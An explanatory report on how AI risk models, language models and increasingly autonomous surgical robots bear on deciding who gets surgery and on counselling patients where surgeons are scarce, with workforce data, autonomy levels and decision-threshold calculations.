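# AI in surgical patient selection and counselling where surgeons are scarce

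## The shortage of surgeons and the decisions around an operation

Patient selection in surgery means deciding whether to offer a patient an operation, which one, and how soon. In counselling, a clinician explains the options and their risks, finds out what the patient wants, and helps the patient decide. Both lead up to consent, the patient's informed and voluntary authorisation of a particular operation. Surgeons have traditionally done most of this work themselves, in outpatient clinics between operating days. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to take over parts of it. Some estimate a patient's chance of dying or suffering a complication, while others explain operations and answer questions in conversation. People who build or promote these systems often cite the shortage of surgeons as a reason to use them, so its size and distribution matter.

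### How few surgeons there are

Most discussions start from the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery, an international expert group that estimated in 2015 that 4.8 billion people, often rounded up to 5 billion, had no access to safe, affordable and timely surgery. Nobody has updated the modelling since. Nepogodiev, Picciochi and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical health policy 2025–35*, thought access was unlikely to have improved over the decade. Hargest and Friebel (2025), in *Controversies and conundrums in global surgery*, suspect that wars, disasters and tighter health budgets have made things worse. The estimate includes people who live near a surgeon but cannot pay, so it does not measure how many people have no surgeon at all.

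A second common figure is the unmet need for operations, which the Commission put at 143 million a year and Nepogodiev and colleagues now put at 160 million or more. They measure need against the Commission's benchmark of 5,000 operations a year per 100,000 people. The number of operations performed worldwide rose from 234 million in 2008 to 266 million in 2019, but need grew faster. A shortfall against a benchmark doesn't show which people need which operation, so someone still has to find that out as part of patient selection.

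Osei‐Kuffour, Banda and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of the Specialist Surgeon Workforce*, tried to identify every specialist surgeon in 12 countries of East, Central and Southern Africa in 2022, leaving out obstetricians and eye surgeons. They found 2,555 for some 412 million people, or 0.62 per 100,000. The density was 0.22 in Mozambique and 3.97 in Namibia. *Closing the global surgical divide* gives a density of about 25 per 100,000 in high-income countries, which is one surgeon for every 4,000 people, compared with one for every 161,000 in the 12 African countries. In the ten countries with earlier data, the number of surgeons rose by 42% between 2015 and 2022, but the population also grew, so the density rose only from 0.53 to 0.59.

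These counts are probably somewhat low. Osei‐Kuffour and colleagues excluded trainees, part-time surgeons and clinicians who operate without a specialist qualification. They could also confirm only 183 surgeons in Tanzania, whereas another review reported 654. Using the higher figure would raise the regional density only slightly, to about 0.73.

The Lancet Commission on Global Surgery set a target of 20 surgeons, anaesthetists and obstetricians combined per 100,000 people by 2030. According to *The correlation between surgical, anaesthetic and obstetric workforce and surgical volume*, the target came from a plot of workforce against maternal survival, in which survival rose steeply up to about 20 and more slowly after that. Vervoort (2025), in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, takes the Commission's targets to imply at least 10 to 20 surgeons per 100,000. About half of the 167 countries with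 data meet the workforce target, according to the *Systematic review of the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery indicators* (2026), but only 39% of the 94 with data meet the target for access. The review also found that most of the modelling studies that fill gaps in the data explain their data or methods poorly.

Rich countries also expect shortages, though much smaller ones. In 2024, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) projected that the United States would be short of 10,100 to 19,900 surgical specialists by 2036. About 155,000 surgeons practise there now (Newman, Tsai and Coffron, 2025, *Surgeon Shortage Calls for Action*), so the gap would be roughly 7% to 13% of the present workforce. Training more surgeons is slow because a general surgeon needs about nine years of medical school and residency, and some surgeons train for 14.

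The US government's Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) projects a shortfall of 141,160 physicians across all specialties in 2038, according to its *State of US Health Care Workforce 2025* (2025). In HRSA's breakdown, published by the trade outlet Becker's in *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038*, supply would cover 91% of demand in general surgery, 88% in orthopaedics and 66% in vascular surgery. I would not rely heavily on any one of these numbers.

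A year earlier, HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected that the supply of general surgeons would meet 99% of demand in 2037, although it projected a larger shortage across all physicians than the later report did, at 187,130.

### No surgeon, or a long wait for one

National averages don't distinguish between two kinds of scarcity, and the difference matters a great deal to patients. In absolute scarcity no surgeon is within reach, while in queue scarcity there is a surgeon but the wait is long. If nothing changes, patients in the first situation get the judgement of a health worker without surgical training, or no judgement at all, and patients in the second get a surgeon's judgement months late.

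The Commission supplied a usable threshold for "within reach", which is two hours' travel to a hospital that can perform an emergency abdominal operation, a caesarean section and the repair of an open fracture. By that kind of measure, absolute scarcity is mostly a problem of poor and rural places, but it varies within poor countries and also occurs in rich ones. In the African survey, 58% of surgeons with a known location worked in places of more than 500,000 people, so a patient in a capital city may have to wait for a surgeon while a patient in a distant village has none. Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, has 3 general surgeons per 100,000 people, according to *Strategies and Recommendations to Improve Accessibility of Essential Surgery in Rural Settings*. That means about one surgeon for the territory's population of some 40,000.

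Surgeons are also unevenly distributed in the United States. Newman and colleagues cite a 2018 government report in which rural areas had on average 69% of the general surgeons they needed, while large metropolitan areas had more than enough. They suggest that this uneven distribution may be a more pressing problem than the total number of surgeons. The gap seems likely to last, as Advisory Board's *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage?* (2026) reports HRSA's projection that in 2038 supply will meet 42% of the demand for physicians outside metropolitan areas and 95% inside them.

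England is the clearest example of queue scarcity. Its National Health Service (NHS) had 7.37 million treatments on the waiting list in August 2026, according to Turner's *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million* (2026). NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026) reports that almost 66% of patients on the list in September had waited less than 18 weeks, the best result in five years. At the end of November 2025, 156,483 people had waited more than a year, according to The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026). The list covers all planned hospital treatment, and many people on it will never need an operation. Waiting times start at referral, so they include the wait for a specialist's decision as well as the wait for treatment.

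Some hospitals would go from having a queue for a surgeon to having no surgeon if one person left. In the countries that Nepogodiev and colleagues discuss, the median number of surgeons is one in first-referral hospitals, the small hospitals to which local clinics send patients, and 20 in large specialist hospitals.

### From referral to consent

Suppose a man of sixty notices a lump in his groin that aches when he lifts things. He has an inguinal hernia, which means a loop of gut, or the fat around it, has pushed through a weak spot in the wall of his abdomen. In a well-staffed health system, several people share the eight decisions made between his noticing the lump and having an operation.

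A family doctor, or in many rural clinics a nurse, first decides whether to refer a patient with a suspected hernia to a surgeon. The surgeon can usually recognise a hernia by examining the patient; if not, a radiologist may be able to diagnose it from an ultrasound scan. Someone must also judge whether the patient's heart, lungs and general health can withstand the anaesthetic and the operation. A specialist nurse often does this for straightforward patients and passes doubtful cases to an anaesthetist. This fitness check often comes after a surgeon has recommended surgery, and it can overturn the recommendation.

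The central decision, called the indication, is whether a patient would do better with the operation than without it. The surgeon normally makes this decision, and for a hernia the answer is not always obvious. A man whose hernia barely troubles him can leave it alone and return if it gets worse, but he then accepts a small risk of strangulation, an emergency in which gut gets stuck in the hernia and loses its blood supply. Repair removes most of that risk but brings others, including lasting groin pain. Surgeons can also err by operating too readily. Nepogodiev and colleagues give the example of arthroscopic subacromial decompression, a keyhole operation for shoulder pain that at best brings no benefit.

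If the decision is to operate, the surgeon chooses between a single open cut and keyhole surgery, and decides whether to reinforce the muscle with a mesh. The surgeon's training and the hospital's equipment limit these choices. The surgeon then grades the urgency, and a booking office uses the grade to set a date. A strangulated hernia goes to theatre within hours, while a painless one can wait for months.

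The remaining steps are explanation and consent. The surgeon, a trainee or a specialist nurse tells the man what the operation involves, what could go wrong and what would happen if he did nothing. He decides whether to consent. The clinician checks that he has understood and that nobody is pressing him, and the signed form only records his decision.

Patient selection consists of deciding whether to operate, which procedure to use and how much priority the patient should have. These decisions rely on the findings from referral, diagnosis and the fitness check. Explanation is part of counselling, which should start earlier than its place in this sequence suggests, because whether a mild hernia needs repair depends partly on how much the patient minds living with it.

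Where surgeons are scarce, the sequence of decisions around an operation often breaks down early. Nepogodiev and colleagues report that 14.2% of inguinal hernia repairs in low- and middle-income countries are emergencies, against 6.8% in high-income ones. They attribute the difference to poor access to planned surgery, which leaves patients to deteriorate until they need urgent treatment. The comparison is only suggestive, because the margins of error overlap slightly and because cost and distance delay patients as well as a lack of surgeons. An emergency also limits the patient's choices. Someone with a strangulated bowel has little time to weigh the options and can no longer choose to watch and wait.

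In this report, "nontechnical tasks" means the clinical work around an operation, other than performing it, such as deciding whether a patient should have the operation. These tasks are different from "non-technical skills", a term surgical educators use for the awareness, judgement, communication, teamwork and leadership that a surgeon needs in the operating theatre alongside manual skill. A surgeon who notices that the anaesthetist is worried and stops to ask why is showing a non-technical skill.

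### Risk models, language models and robots

A risk model uses facts about the patient, including age, blood results and other illnesses, to estimate the chance of an outcome such as death within 30 days of surgery. A simple version gives each fact a weight, adds the weights up and converts the total into a probability. Machine-learning versions find more complicated patterns in past patients' records. Seifi, Sahrai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery*, report that machine-learning models predict complications after keyhole removal of the stomach for cancer better than conventional regression models do. Researchers usually score these models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the complication than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and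 a perfect model scores 1. One model that Seifi and colleagues describe, for leaks from the stump of bowel left after stomach surgery, scored about 0.86. They also warn that most such models are built from the records of a few hospitals and may do worse elsewhere.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text, first to predict what comes next and then to follow instructions. It can read a referral letter, answer a patient's question and hold a conversation. Unlike a risk model, which takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, an LLM takes whatever a person writes and replies in ordinary language, which makes it the natural candidate for counselling. It can also make false statements that read as fluently as true ones.

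Surgeons control the surgical robots now common in hospitals. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a research version of the widely used da Vinci system. The operator sits at a console with a three-dimensional view from a camera inside the body and uses two hand controllers and foot pedals. The robot's arms reproduce the hand movements with small instruments. Surgeons use these robots for operations such as hernia repair and gallbladder removal. Robots differ in machine autonomy, meaning how far they act without a human deciding or approving each step, and researchers are trying to increase it.

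Hansen and colleagues cite the shortage of surgeons as their motive for training a robot to clip and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery by itself. They recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. They excluded about one specimen in ten because of abnormal anatomy. In a hospital, patient selection would include deciding which patients are suitable for such a robot.

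## What autonomy means for surgical robots and for clinical software

Engineers usually grade a surgical robot's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. A 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics* proposed the scale, adapting the levels used for self-driving cars. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, describes what a robot can do at each level up to 4. It omits level 5 because nobody had built a relevant example.

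| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the surgeon's movements but never takes over | Mako, for joint replacement |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task that the surgeon has set | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up or adjusts a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants |
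| 4, high autonomy | Plans and performs a series of tasks, replanning if necessary | None in routine use |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation without human involvement | None |

With AquaBeam, the surgeon uses a camera and ultrasound to map the prostate and plan the treatment, and the robot then directs the water jet. With TSolution One, software drafts the plan from the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor.

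Attanasio and colleagues also distinguish automatic machines, which follow set rules and cope only with small variations, from autonomous ones, which can make a new plan. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan made from a scan stays accurate during the operation. But soft organs shift and deform, which is one reason robots that operate on the abdomen have stayed at the bottom of the scale.

### What the US regulator has cleared

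Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, looked for every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and December 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots. They classified 42 (86%) as level 1 autonomy, four (8%) as level 2, three (6%) as level 3, and none as level 4 or 5.

The survey's version of the scale starts at level 1, so it counts da Vinci as level 1, while Attanasio and colleagues count it as level 0. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* can therefore put most commercial systems at level 0 without contradicting the survey.

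The three robots at level 3 do narrow jobs. One mills bone, one positions the needle for prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes the same 6% as able to suture or handle tissue by themselves, which doesn't match the systems Lee and colleagues list. All the robots at levels 2 and 3 require the surgeon to review the proposed action and decide whether the robot should carry it out.

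Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their FDA records, although all three at level 3 did. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", where each new robot differs a little from the one before, until the FDA clears a much more complex machine than the original comparison could justify.

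Since the survey, the FDA has cleared more robots, including a knee-replacement robot from Monogram Technologies in March 2025. Zimmer Biomet (2025), the implant maker that acquired Monogram, calls the robot semi-autonomous and expects to sell it with Zimmer Biomet implants by early 2027. According to Becker's Spine Review's *6 spine, orthopedic robots in the headlines*, in 2025 the FDA also cleared Dynamis, a spine robot with two arms for guiding the surgeon and one for navigation. If the arms only guide, the robot would be at level 1.

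Monogram is also testing a version that it calls fully autonomous, in which the robot saws the bone. The trade outlet MedTech Dive reported that the first patient had the operation in Ahmedabad, India, in a trial of 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. MedTech Dive later reported that Zimmer Biomet plans to launch this version in late 2027 or early 2028. The company's label "fully autonomous" refers to the cutting, not to level 5 autonomy, and the trial's investigators still had to decide whose knee to replace.

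### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiment

Robots have operated with more autonomy in the laboratory than in hospitals. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot called STAR sutured pig intestine, but it relied on a special endoscope and on fluorescent markers that people placed on the tissue. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needed neither. It controlled a research version of da Vinci and, without anyone steering it, clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on outside the body.

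The team divided this stage of gallbladder removal into 17 steps. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the duct and cuts it, then does the same to the artery. Eight of the steps only return the instrument to its starting position so that someone can reload a clip or change the tool.

SRT-H learned by imitation from the 18,000 recorded demonstrations. In an interview in Medical Design Briefs' *Autonomous Surgery*, the senior author, Axel Krieger, described these as videos of expert surgeons. But Hansen and colleagues, who published the recordings, report that two non-clinical research assistants controlled the robot after a surgical resident trained them. The assistants also deliberately put the instruments in wrong positions and recorded how to recover.

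*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the system's two parts. Every three seconds, a planner takes the five latest camera images and produces an instruction in ordinary words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. It also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, issues a correction instead, such as to move the robot's right arm to the right. A second model turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly identified whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time.

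Being able to correct mistakes matters because small errors add up over a long procedure, as the team's project page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), points out. A robot that got each of 17 steps right 99% of the time, but could not correct its errors, would complete the sequence only 84% of the time. SRT-H made mistakes, such as reaching for both tubes at once, but corrected them.

Eight successes are also a small sample. A robot that failed on one gallbladder in four would still complete eight in a row about 10% of the time. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer.

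The robot had much less to decide than a surgeon does. People dissected the tissue beforehand to expose the duct and artery, reloaded the clips and swapped the instruments. The order of the steps was fixed. The robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing, and the cameras on its wrists were too bulky for the small openings used in keyhole surgery, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. By Attanasio and colleagues' definitions, SRT-H comes closest to level 3, since it chose its next task within a plan made by people.

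The SRT-H test also involved no patient. It started after the point at which a surgeon in a hospital would have decided whether to operate.

### Live animals and first patients

Several teams have since reported work on living tissue. The Chinese University of Hong Kong trained a system entirely in simulation, then had it perform several surgical tasks in a live animal, according to CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025). The patent firm Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* describes a company test that covered much more of an operation. It says that the Toumai robot removed a live pig's gallbladder, using a model trained on 23,000 recorded operations, and got 88% of the steps right at the first attempt. The robot finished the rest "with minimal correction", so it is unclear how much help it had. I'd treat the Toumai result as a promising company report, but as weaker evidence than SRT-H.

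In 2026, two humanoid robots working side by side removed a gallbladder from a large live animal, and in another operation a single humanoid did so with a human assistant, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery*. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) identifies the animals as pigs. Despite their human shape, the robots belong at level 0 of autonomy because surgeons controlled them remotely throughout.

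Other projects automate a supporting task and leave the cutting to the surgeon. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera through complete soft-tissue operations on living subjects. It gave better views than a human assistant did, and users reported a lower workload. In eye surgery, Horizon Surgical's robot uses AI to identify tissues inside the eye and guide its arms. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that a surgeon has operated with it in a first trial on people.

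Surgeons in ordinary hospitals still control the operation, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. One obstacle to greater autonomy is a lack of training data, because few recordings include the robot's movements as well as the video. *SurgVIL* (2026) tries to get around this by learning from openly available surgical videos.

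### What the scale leaves out

Every level on the scale describes what happens after someone has decided to operate. TSolution One plans how to cut a bone, but only after a surgeon has concluded that the patient needs a new joint. Even a level 4 robot, which would interpret scans and devise its own surgical plan, would only plan how to operate. The definitions don't cover whether to operate or who should explain the choice to the patient.

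This limit is reasonable for a scale that engineers designed for robots, but it becomes a problem when people use the scale to judge how far AI has entered surgery as a whole. For example, a hospital's robots could all be at level 0 even if the hospital let software reject half of its referrals.

Nontechnical tasks can instead be graded by asking who starts the task, who decides, who can stop it, and whether the result can be undone. The table applies these questions to four systems, of which only the last is hypothetical.

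| System | Who starts the task? | Who decides? | Who can stop it? | Can the result be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk calculator | A clinician, by entering the patient's details | The clinician | The clinician, by ignoring the number | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| LLM that recommends cases for review | Software, when a referral arrives | A clinician for the recommended cases; in effect the LLM for the others | The clinician, but only for cases he or she sees | Often, if someone finds a missed patient in time |
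| Telephone agent | Software, on a schedule | The agent chooses what to say; the patient chooses how to respond | The patient, by hanging up, or the hospital, by ending the calls | Usually, with another call before the operation |
| Robot that accepts or refuses patients | Software, when a referral arrives | The robot | The patient, for an offer; a refusal needs a human to overrule it | A refusal can, at the cost of delay; an operation mostly can't |

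The risk calculator looks the safest of the four, but that depends on how a hospital uses it. If a hospital refuses planned surgery to anyone with a predicted risk of death above 5%, the calculator's output determines who is refused, even though a clinician still enters the details and the software hasn't changed. A grade therefore has to describe how a particular clinic uses a system, and can't be based on the product's name or regulatory clearance alone.

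When an LLM recommends cases, as the triage tool that researchers at Stanford have tested does, the main concern is the patients it leaves out. A surgeon can reject a poor recommendation in a minute, but if the LLM misses someone who needs surgery, no surgeon may ever open the file. Calling the system "advisory" hides this difference, so it helps to ask separately who decides for the patients it recommends and for those it doesn't.

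A telephone agent such as Dora, which makes automated calls to surgical patients, holds a whole conversation without a clinician approving each sentence. The patient can hang up, but this only helps if they realise something is wrong, and a confident but mistaken answer about whether to stop a medicine gives them no reason to hang up. Such a mistake is easy to correct if someone notices it the day before the operation, but may be impossible to correct once the operation is over.

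If the hypothetical robot wrongly accepts a patient, the patient still has to consent, so a person has at least one more chance to object. If it wrongly refuses a patient, the process ends, and the patient may not know that a surgeon would have decided differently. Refusals would therefore need their own route of appeal, even though they look like the cautious choice.

### Software without a robot, and a robot without an indication

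Selection and counselling mostly involve information. A surgeon reads a referral letter, looks at scans and blood results, asks the patient questions and makes a recommendation. An LLM can receive much of the same information, and return a recommendation or an explanation, through a hospital's records or a telephone line. Because it needs no arms, sterile instruments or operating theatre, software can take over large parts of these tasks while robots are still learning to place clips on pig tissue.

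Physical examination is the main exception, because software on a phone can't feel for a hernia. A nurse could examine the patient and enter the findings, but the software would then depend on the nurse's skill. Someone also still has to perform any operation the software recommends.

A level 5 robot could perform a flawless hernia repair on a man who would have been happier leaving the hernia alone. A robot that caused fewer complications would make surgery worthwhile for more people, but somebody would still have to weigh its complication rate together with each patient's health and wishes.

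A manufacturer could build selection software into the same machine. That would be a second function, and the four questions would need separate answers for it. Good surgical results wouldn't show that the software chose patients well. Testing it would require following up the patients it refused as well as those who had surgery.

People who work on surgical robots generally expect humans to keep these choices. Krieger says that the robot may take over suturing, clipping or cutting while the surgeon supervises and makes the higher-level decisions. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) likewise predicts that surgeons will increasingly supervise, coordinate and make high-level decisions, but warns that AI advice could confuse a team about who is in charge and who is liable. Neither prediction follows from the technology, because the information-based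 part of a surgeon's job looks easier to automate than the manual part. The division of labour they describe will therefore last only if hospitals and regulators choose to keep it.

The two kinds of decision can also be hard to separate during an operation. A surgeon who finds unexpected disease, or realises that finishing as planned would damage a nerve, must decide whether to stop, continue or do something else. The patient is under anaesthetic and can't be counselled or asked. A robot that made this choice would be deciding about the indication again.

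### What patients would accept

Patients seem to make a similar distinction between movement and judgement. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The interviewers described robots that could perform some actions without the surgeon's control and asked patients how willing they would be to have such an operation. About 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing.

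Participants' willingness to give a robot control depended on what it would control. For surgical instruments, 43% were highly willing according to the paper's main results, or 46% according to its summary. For decisions that could leave the patient with a disability, 14% were. All the participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the work. Several worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over when one failed.

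The results on counselling are less clear. Wu and colleagues asked patients separately how much control surgeons and robots should have over six parts of surgical care. Nearly everyone wanted surgeons to have a high level of control over all six. Yet 32% also supported a high level of robot control over "considering patient preferences", not far below the 38% who supported it for instruments. The patients may have imagined a machine that reliably took their wishes into account, or they may have understood the question differently. None of the six parts was explicitly the decision to operate, so the study doesn't show whether patients would let a machine make it.

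The sample and interview method also limit what one can conclude. The researchers contacted 572 patients to get 50 interviews, and people who dislike the idea of robots may have been less inclined to take part. The interviewers listed several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery before asking their questions. More importantly for places without surgeons, everyone in the study had been able to get an operation, so the interviews don't show whether people with no surgeon would insist on having one in the room. A few participants did see the appeal for remote hospitals, including a woman who had travelled four hours for her operation.

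Of the 50 patients, 49 wanted an explanation of how the robot would be used, 44 wanted to hear about the risk of unexpected complications, and 43 asked about the team's experience. Many compared being told about the robot to being told that a trainee would take part in the operation. They saw this information, and the option to refuse the robot, as part of their self-determination.

Patients may misunderstand what robots do. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026), in *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, surveyed 116 spine patients at a Los Angeles hospital, and 69% believed a robot could perform most or all of the operation. Spine robots mainly help surgeons plan and line up screws. 73% had no preference about using a robot if the surgeon and the operation were otherwise the same. Among 15 patients who had already had robot-assisted surgery, three weren't sure whether a robot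 had been involved.

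## How predictions of risk and benefit bear on who is offered surgery

A surgeon or software program deciding whether to operate has to compare the patient's likely outcomes with surgery to the prognosis without it. The decision depends mainly on the difference between the two, called the treatment effect. Most surgical risk models estimate only operative risk, which is the chance of a bad outcome, such as death within 30 days, if the patient has the operation.

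### High risk and large benefit

Imagine two patients with different diseases. Without surgery, patient A has a 40% chance of dying within a year and patient B has a 2% chance. An operation would halve each patient's chance of dying of the disease, but the operation itself kills 5% of patients like A, who is frail, and 2% of patients like B.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death within a year without surgery | 40% | 2% |
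| Risk of dying of the disease despite surgery | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of dying from the operation | 5% | 2% |
| Total risk of death within a year with surgery | 25% | 3% |
| Change due to surgery | 15 points lower | 1 point higher |

Surgery would prevent 15 deaths among 100 patients like A and cause one among 100 patients like B. A surgeon who gave priority to patients with the lowest operative risk would still choose B over A, and a hospital that refused planned surgery to anyone with an operative risk above 4% would turn A away.

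Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, discuss a similar patient, who is frail and has kidney disease and newly diagnosed gut cancer. Complications are likely, but the operation may still be worthwhile if the outlook with other treatment is poor. They warn that an LLM explaining a risk score should not turn a high chance of complications into advice against surgery. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) makes the same point about heart failure, that an algorithm can identify patients with severe disease without showing whether a transplant is their best option.

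Surgery can also reduce pain and improve function, and counting these benefits alongside survival can reverse the ranking. Suppose B's disease is painful, and surgery would improve B's quality of life as much as a new hip does. *Modeling Health Effects of Alternative Treatment Options during Surgical Delay* (van Alphen, Venema and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvement as a rise from 0.71 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 means death and 1 means full health. If B can expect ten more years after surviving the first, surgery adds about 1.3 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health, after subtracting the extra risk of death. If A can expect only three more years, at a quality of 0.6, surgery adds about 0.3 QALYs, so B now gains more than A.

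That result depends heavily on how much B minds the pain. If B rated life without surgery at 0.84 instead of 0.71, the gain would almost disappear. The hip figures came from a panel of 25 doctors, and B's own ratings may differ. In the same study, patients with advanced cancer of the voice box had a five-year survival of about 44% whether they had surgery or chemotherapy with radiation, but the doctors rated life after surgery at 0.51 and life after chemotherapy with radiation at 0.61. As with a mild hernia, the better choice depends on what the patient wants.

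### What the established calculators predict

The American College of Surgeons offers a free online calculator, ACS NSQIP, built from the records of about 1.4 million patients at 393 US hospitals. A clinician enters 21 facts about the patient and the planned operation, and the calculator estimates the chances of nine main outcomes within 30 days, according to *Tools and scores for general and cardiovascular perioperative risk assessment*. It generally predicts death and kidney failure well and some other complications poorly.

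*Predicting Laparotomy Outcomes* describes Britain's NELA model, which predicts only death within 30 days of an emergency laparotomy, an urgent operation in which the surgeon opens the abdomen. Japanese researchers have built many calculators from a national registry. *Which Method Best Predicts Postoperative Complications* gives their AUCs as 0.71 to 0.90 for death and 0.50 to 0.88 for complications, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

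Calculators like these can still improve on a surgeon's own estimate. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* reports that surgeons overestimated the risk of death in all but one study, and that risk tools did better than surgeons in six of seven comparisons. A surgeon who overestimates operative risk may refuse patients who would do well, so a good calculator could get more people an operation.

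But the calculator predicts only what happens if the patient has surgery. Randomised trials compare outcomes with and without surgery, but mostly as an average over all participants. *From algorithms to action* (2022) points out that, in cancer treatment, measuring the effect separately in every relevant subgroup would take an infeasible number of patients.

### The threshold for operating

Sometimes the main uncertainty is whether the patient has the disease at all. A surgeon who suspects appendicitis has to act before a pathologist can examine the appendix. The classic rule for such decisions comes from Pauker and Kassirer, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain how it works. Let p be the probability that the patient will benefit, B the benefit of a needed operation and H the harm of a needless one. Operating has an expected benefit of p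 × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H, so the benefit is larger when

p > H / (H + B).

If a needed appendicectomy does 19 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold for operating is a 5% probability of appendicitis. Among patients at that threshold, a surgeon following the rule would remove, on average, 19 healthy appendices for every diseased one. A model can estimate the probability of appendicitis (p), but the benefit (B) and harm (H) depend on how well the operation works and how the patient values the possible outcomes.

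A different threshold applies when the diagnosis is certain and the operation lowers the risk of a later event. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate it by dividing the risk that treatment adds by the proportion of the original risk that it removes. For patient A, 5% divided by one half gives a threshold of 10%. A's risk without surgery is 40%, so surgery is worthwhile. For B the threshold is 4% and the risk is only 2%, so it is not. Patients can also give the harm more weight. If A thought dying from the operation was twice as bad as dying of the disease, perhaps because it would come sooner, the threshold would double to 20% and A should still have surgery. These calculations assume that an operation removes the same proportion of risk in sicker and healthier patients, which nobody can verify for an individual.

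Decision curve analysis uses the same trade-off to score a whole model. It counts true positives, the patients whom the model correctly selects for an operation, and false positives, those whom it selects needlessly. For n patients and a threshold of pt,

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × pt/(1 − pt).

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the last term of the net benefit formula to an exchange rate. At a threshold of 10%, missing one case is as bad as nine unnecessary interventions. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the ratio for prostate biopsies at a threshold of 20%, where missing one case is as bad as four unnecessary biopsies. An analyst calculates the model's net benefit across the thresholds that reasonable patients might choose, and compares it with that of operating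 on everyone and of operating on no one. If either of those policies has a higher net benefit, the hospital doesn't need the model.

Males, Kumric and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Reduce Unnecessary Surgeries?*, give enough detail to try this on a real surgical model. They studied 623 adults who had an appendicectomy at a hospital in Split, Croatia, 66 of whom turned out to have a normal appendix. Their best model used symptoms and blood tests and had an AUC of 0.765. They tried six cut-offs, which differed in how many cases of appendicitis the model could miss.

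At the strictest cut-off, the model would spare about four in every 1,000 such patients a needless operation and miss about two with appendicitis. By the net benefit formula, this is better than operating on everyone only if a needless appendicectomy is at least half as bad as a missed appendicitis. At the loosest cut-off, the model would spare 24 patients and miss 41, so a needless appendicectomy would have to be about 1.7 times as bad as a missed appendicitis, a ratio few surgeons or patients would accept.

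A needless appendicectomy causes complications in 10% to 12% of patients. A missed case is also less dangerous because Males and colleagues intend a low-risk result to lead to further observation or a scan rather than discharge. The strict cut-off might therefore be worth using, but it would change the plan for only about six patients in 1,000.

### When theatre hours run out

The threshold rule assumes that everyone who meets the threshold can have an operation. If a hospital has a fixed number of theatre hours, operating on one patient means not operating on another. To get the most benefit from those hours, the hospital would divide each patient's expected benefit by the length of the operation, rank patients from highest to lowest and work down the list until the time ran out.

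Suppose six hours of operating time are left. A surgeon could perform one six-hour operation that adds 1 QALY, or three two-hour operations that add 0.5 QALYs each. The long operation does the most for any single patient, but the short ones rank higher because they yield 0.25 QALYs an hour, against about 0.17, and so add 1.5 QALYs in total. The benefit per hour for the last patient who fits on the list becomes the new threshold, which rises as hours become scarcer. The ranking is only approximate near the end of the list, because an operation can't be split to fit the time left.

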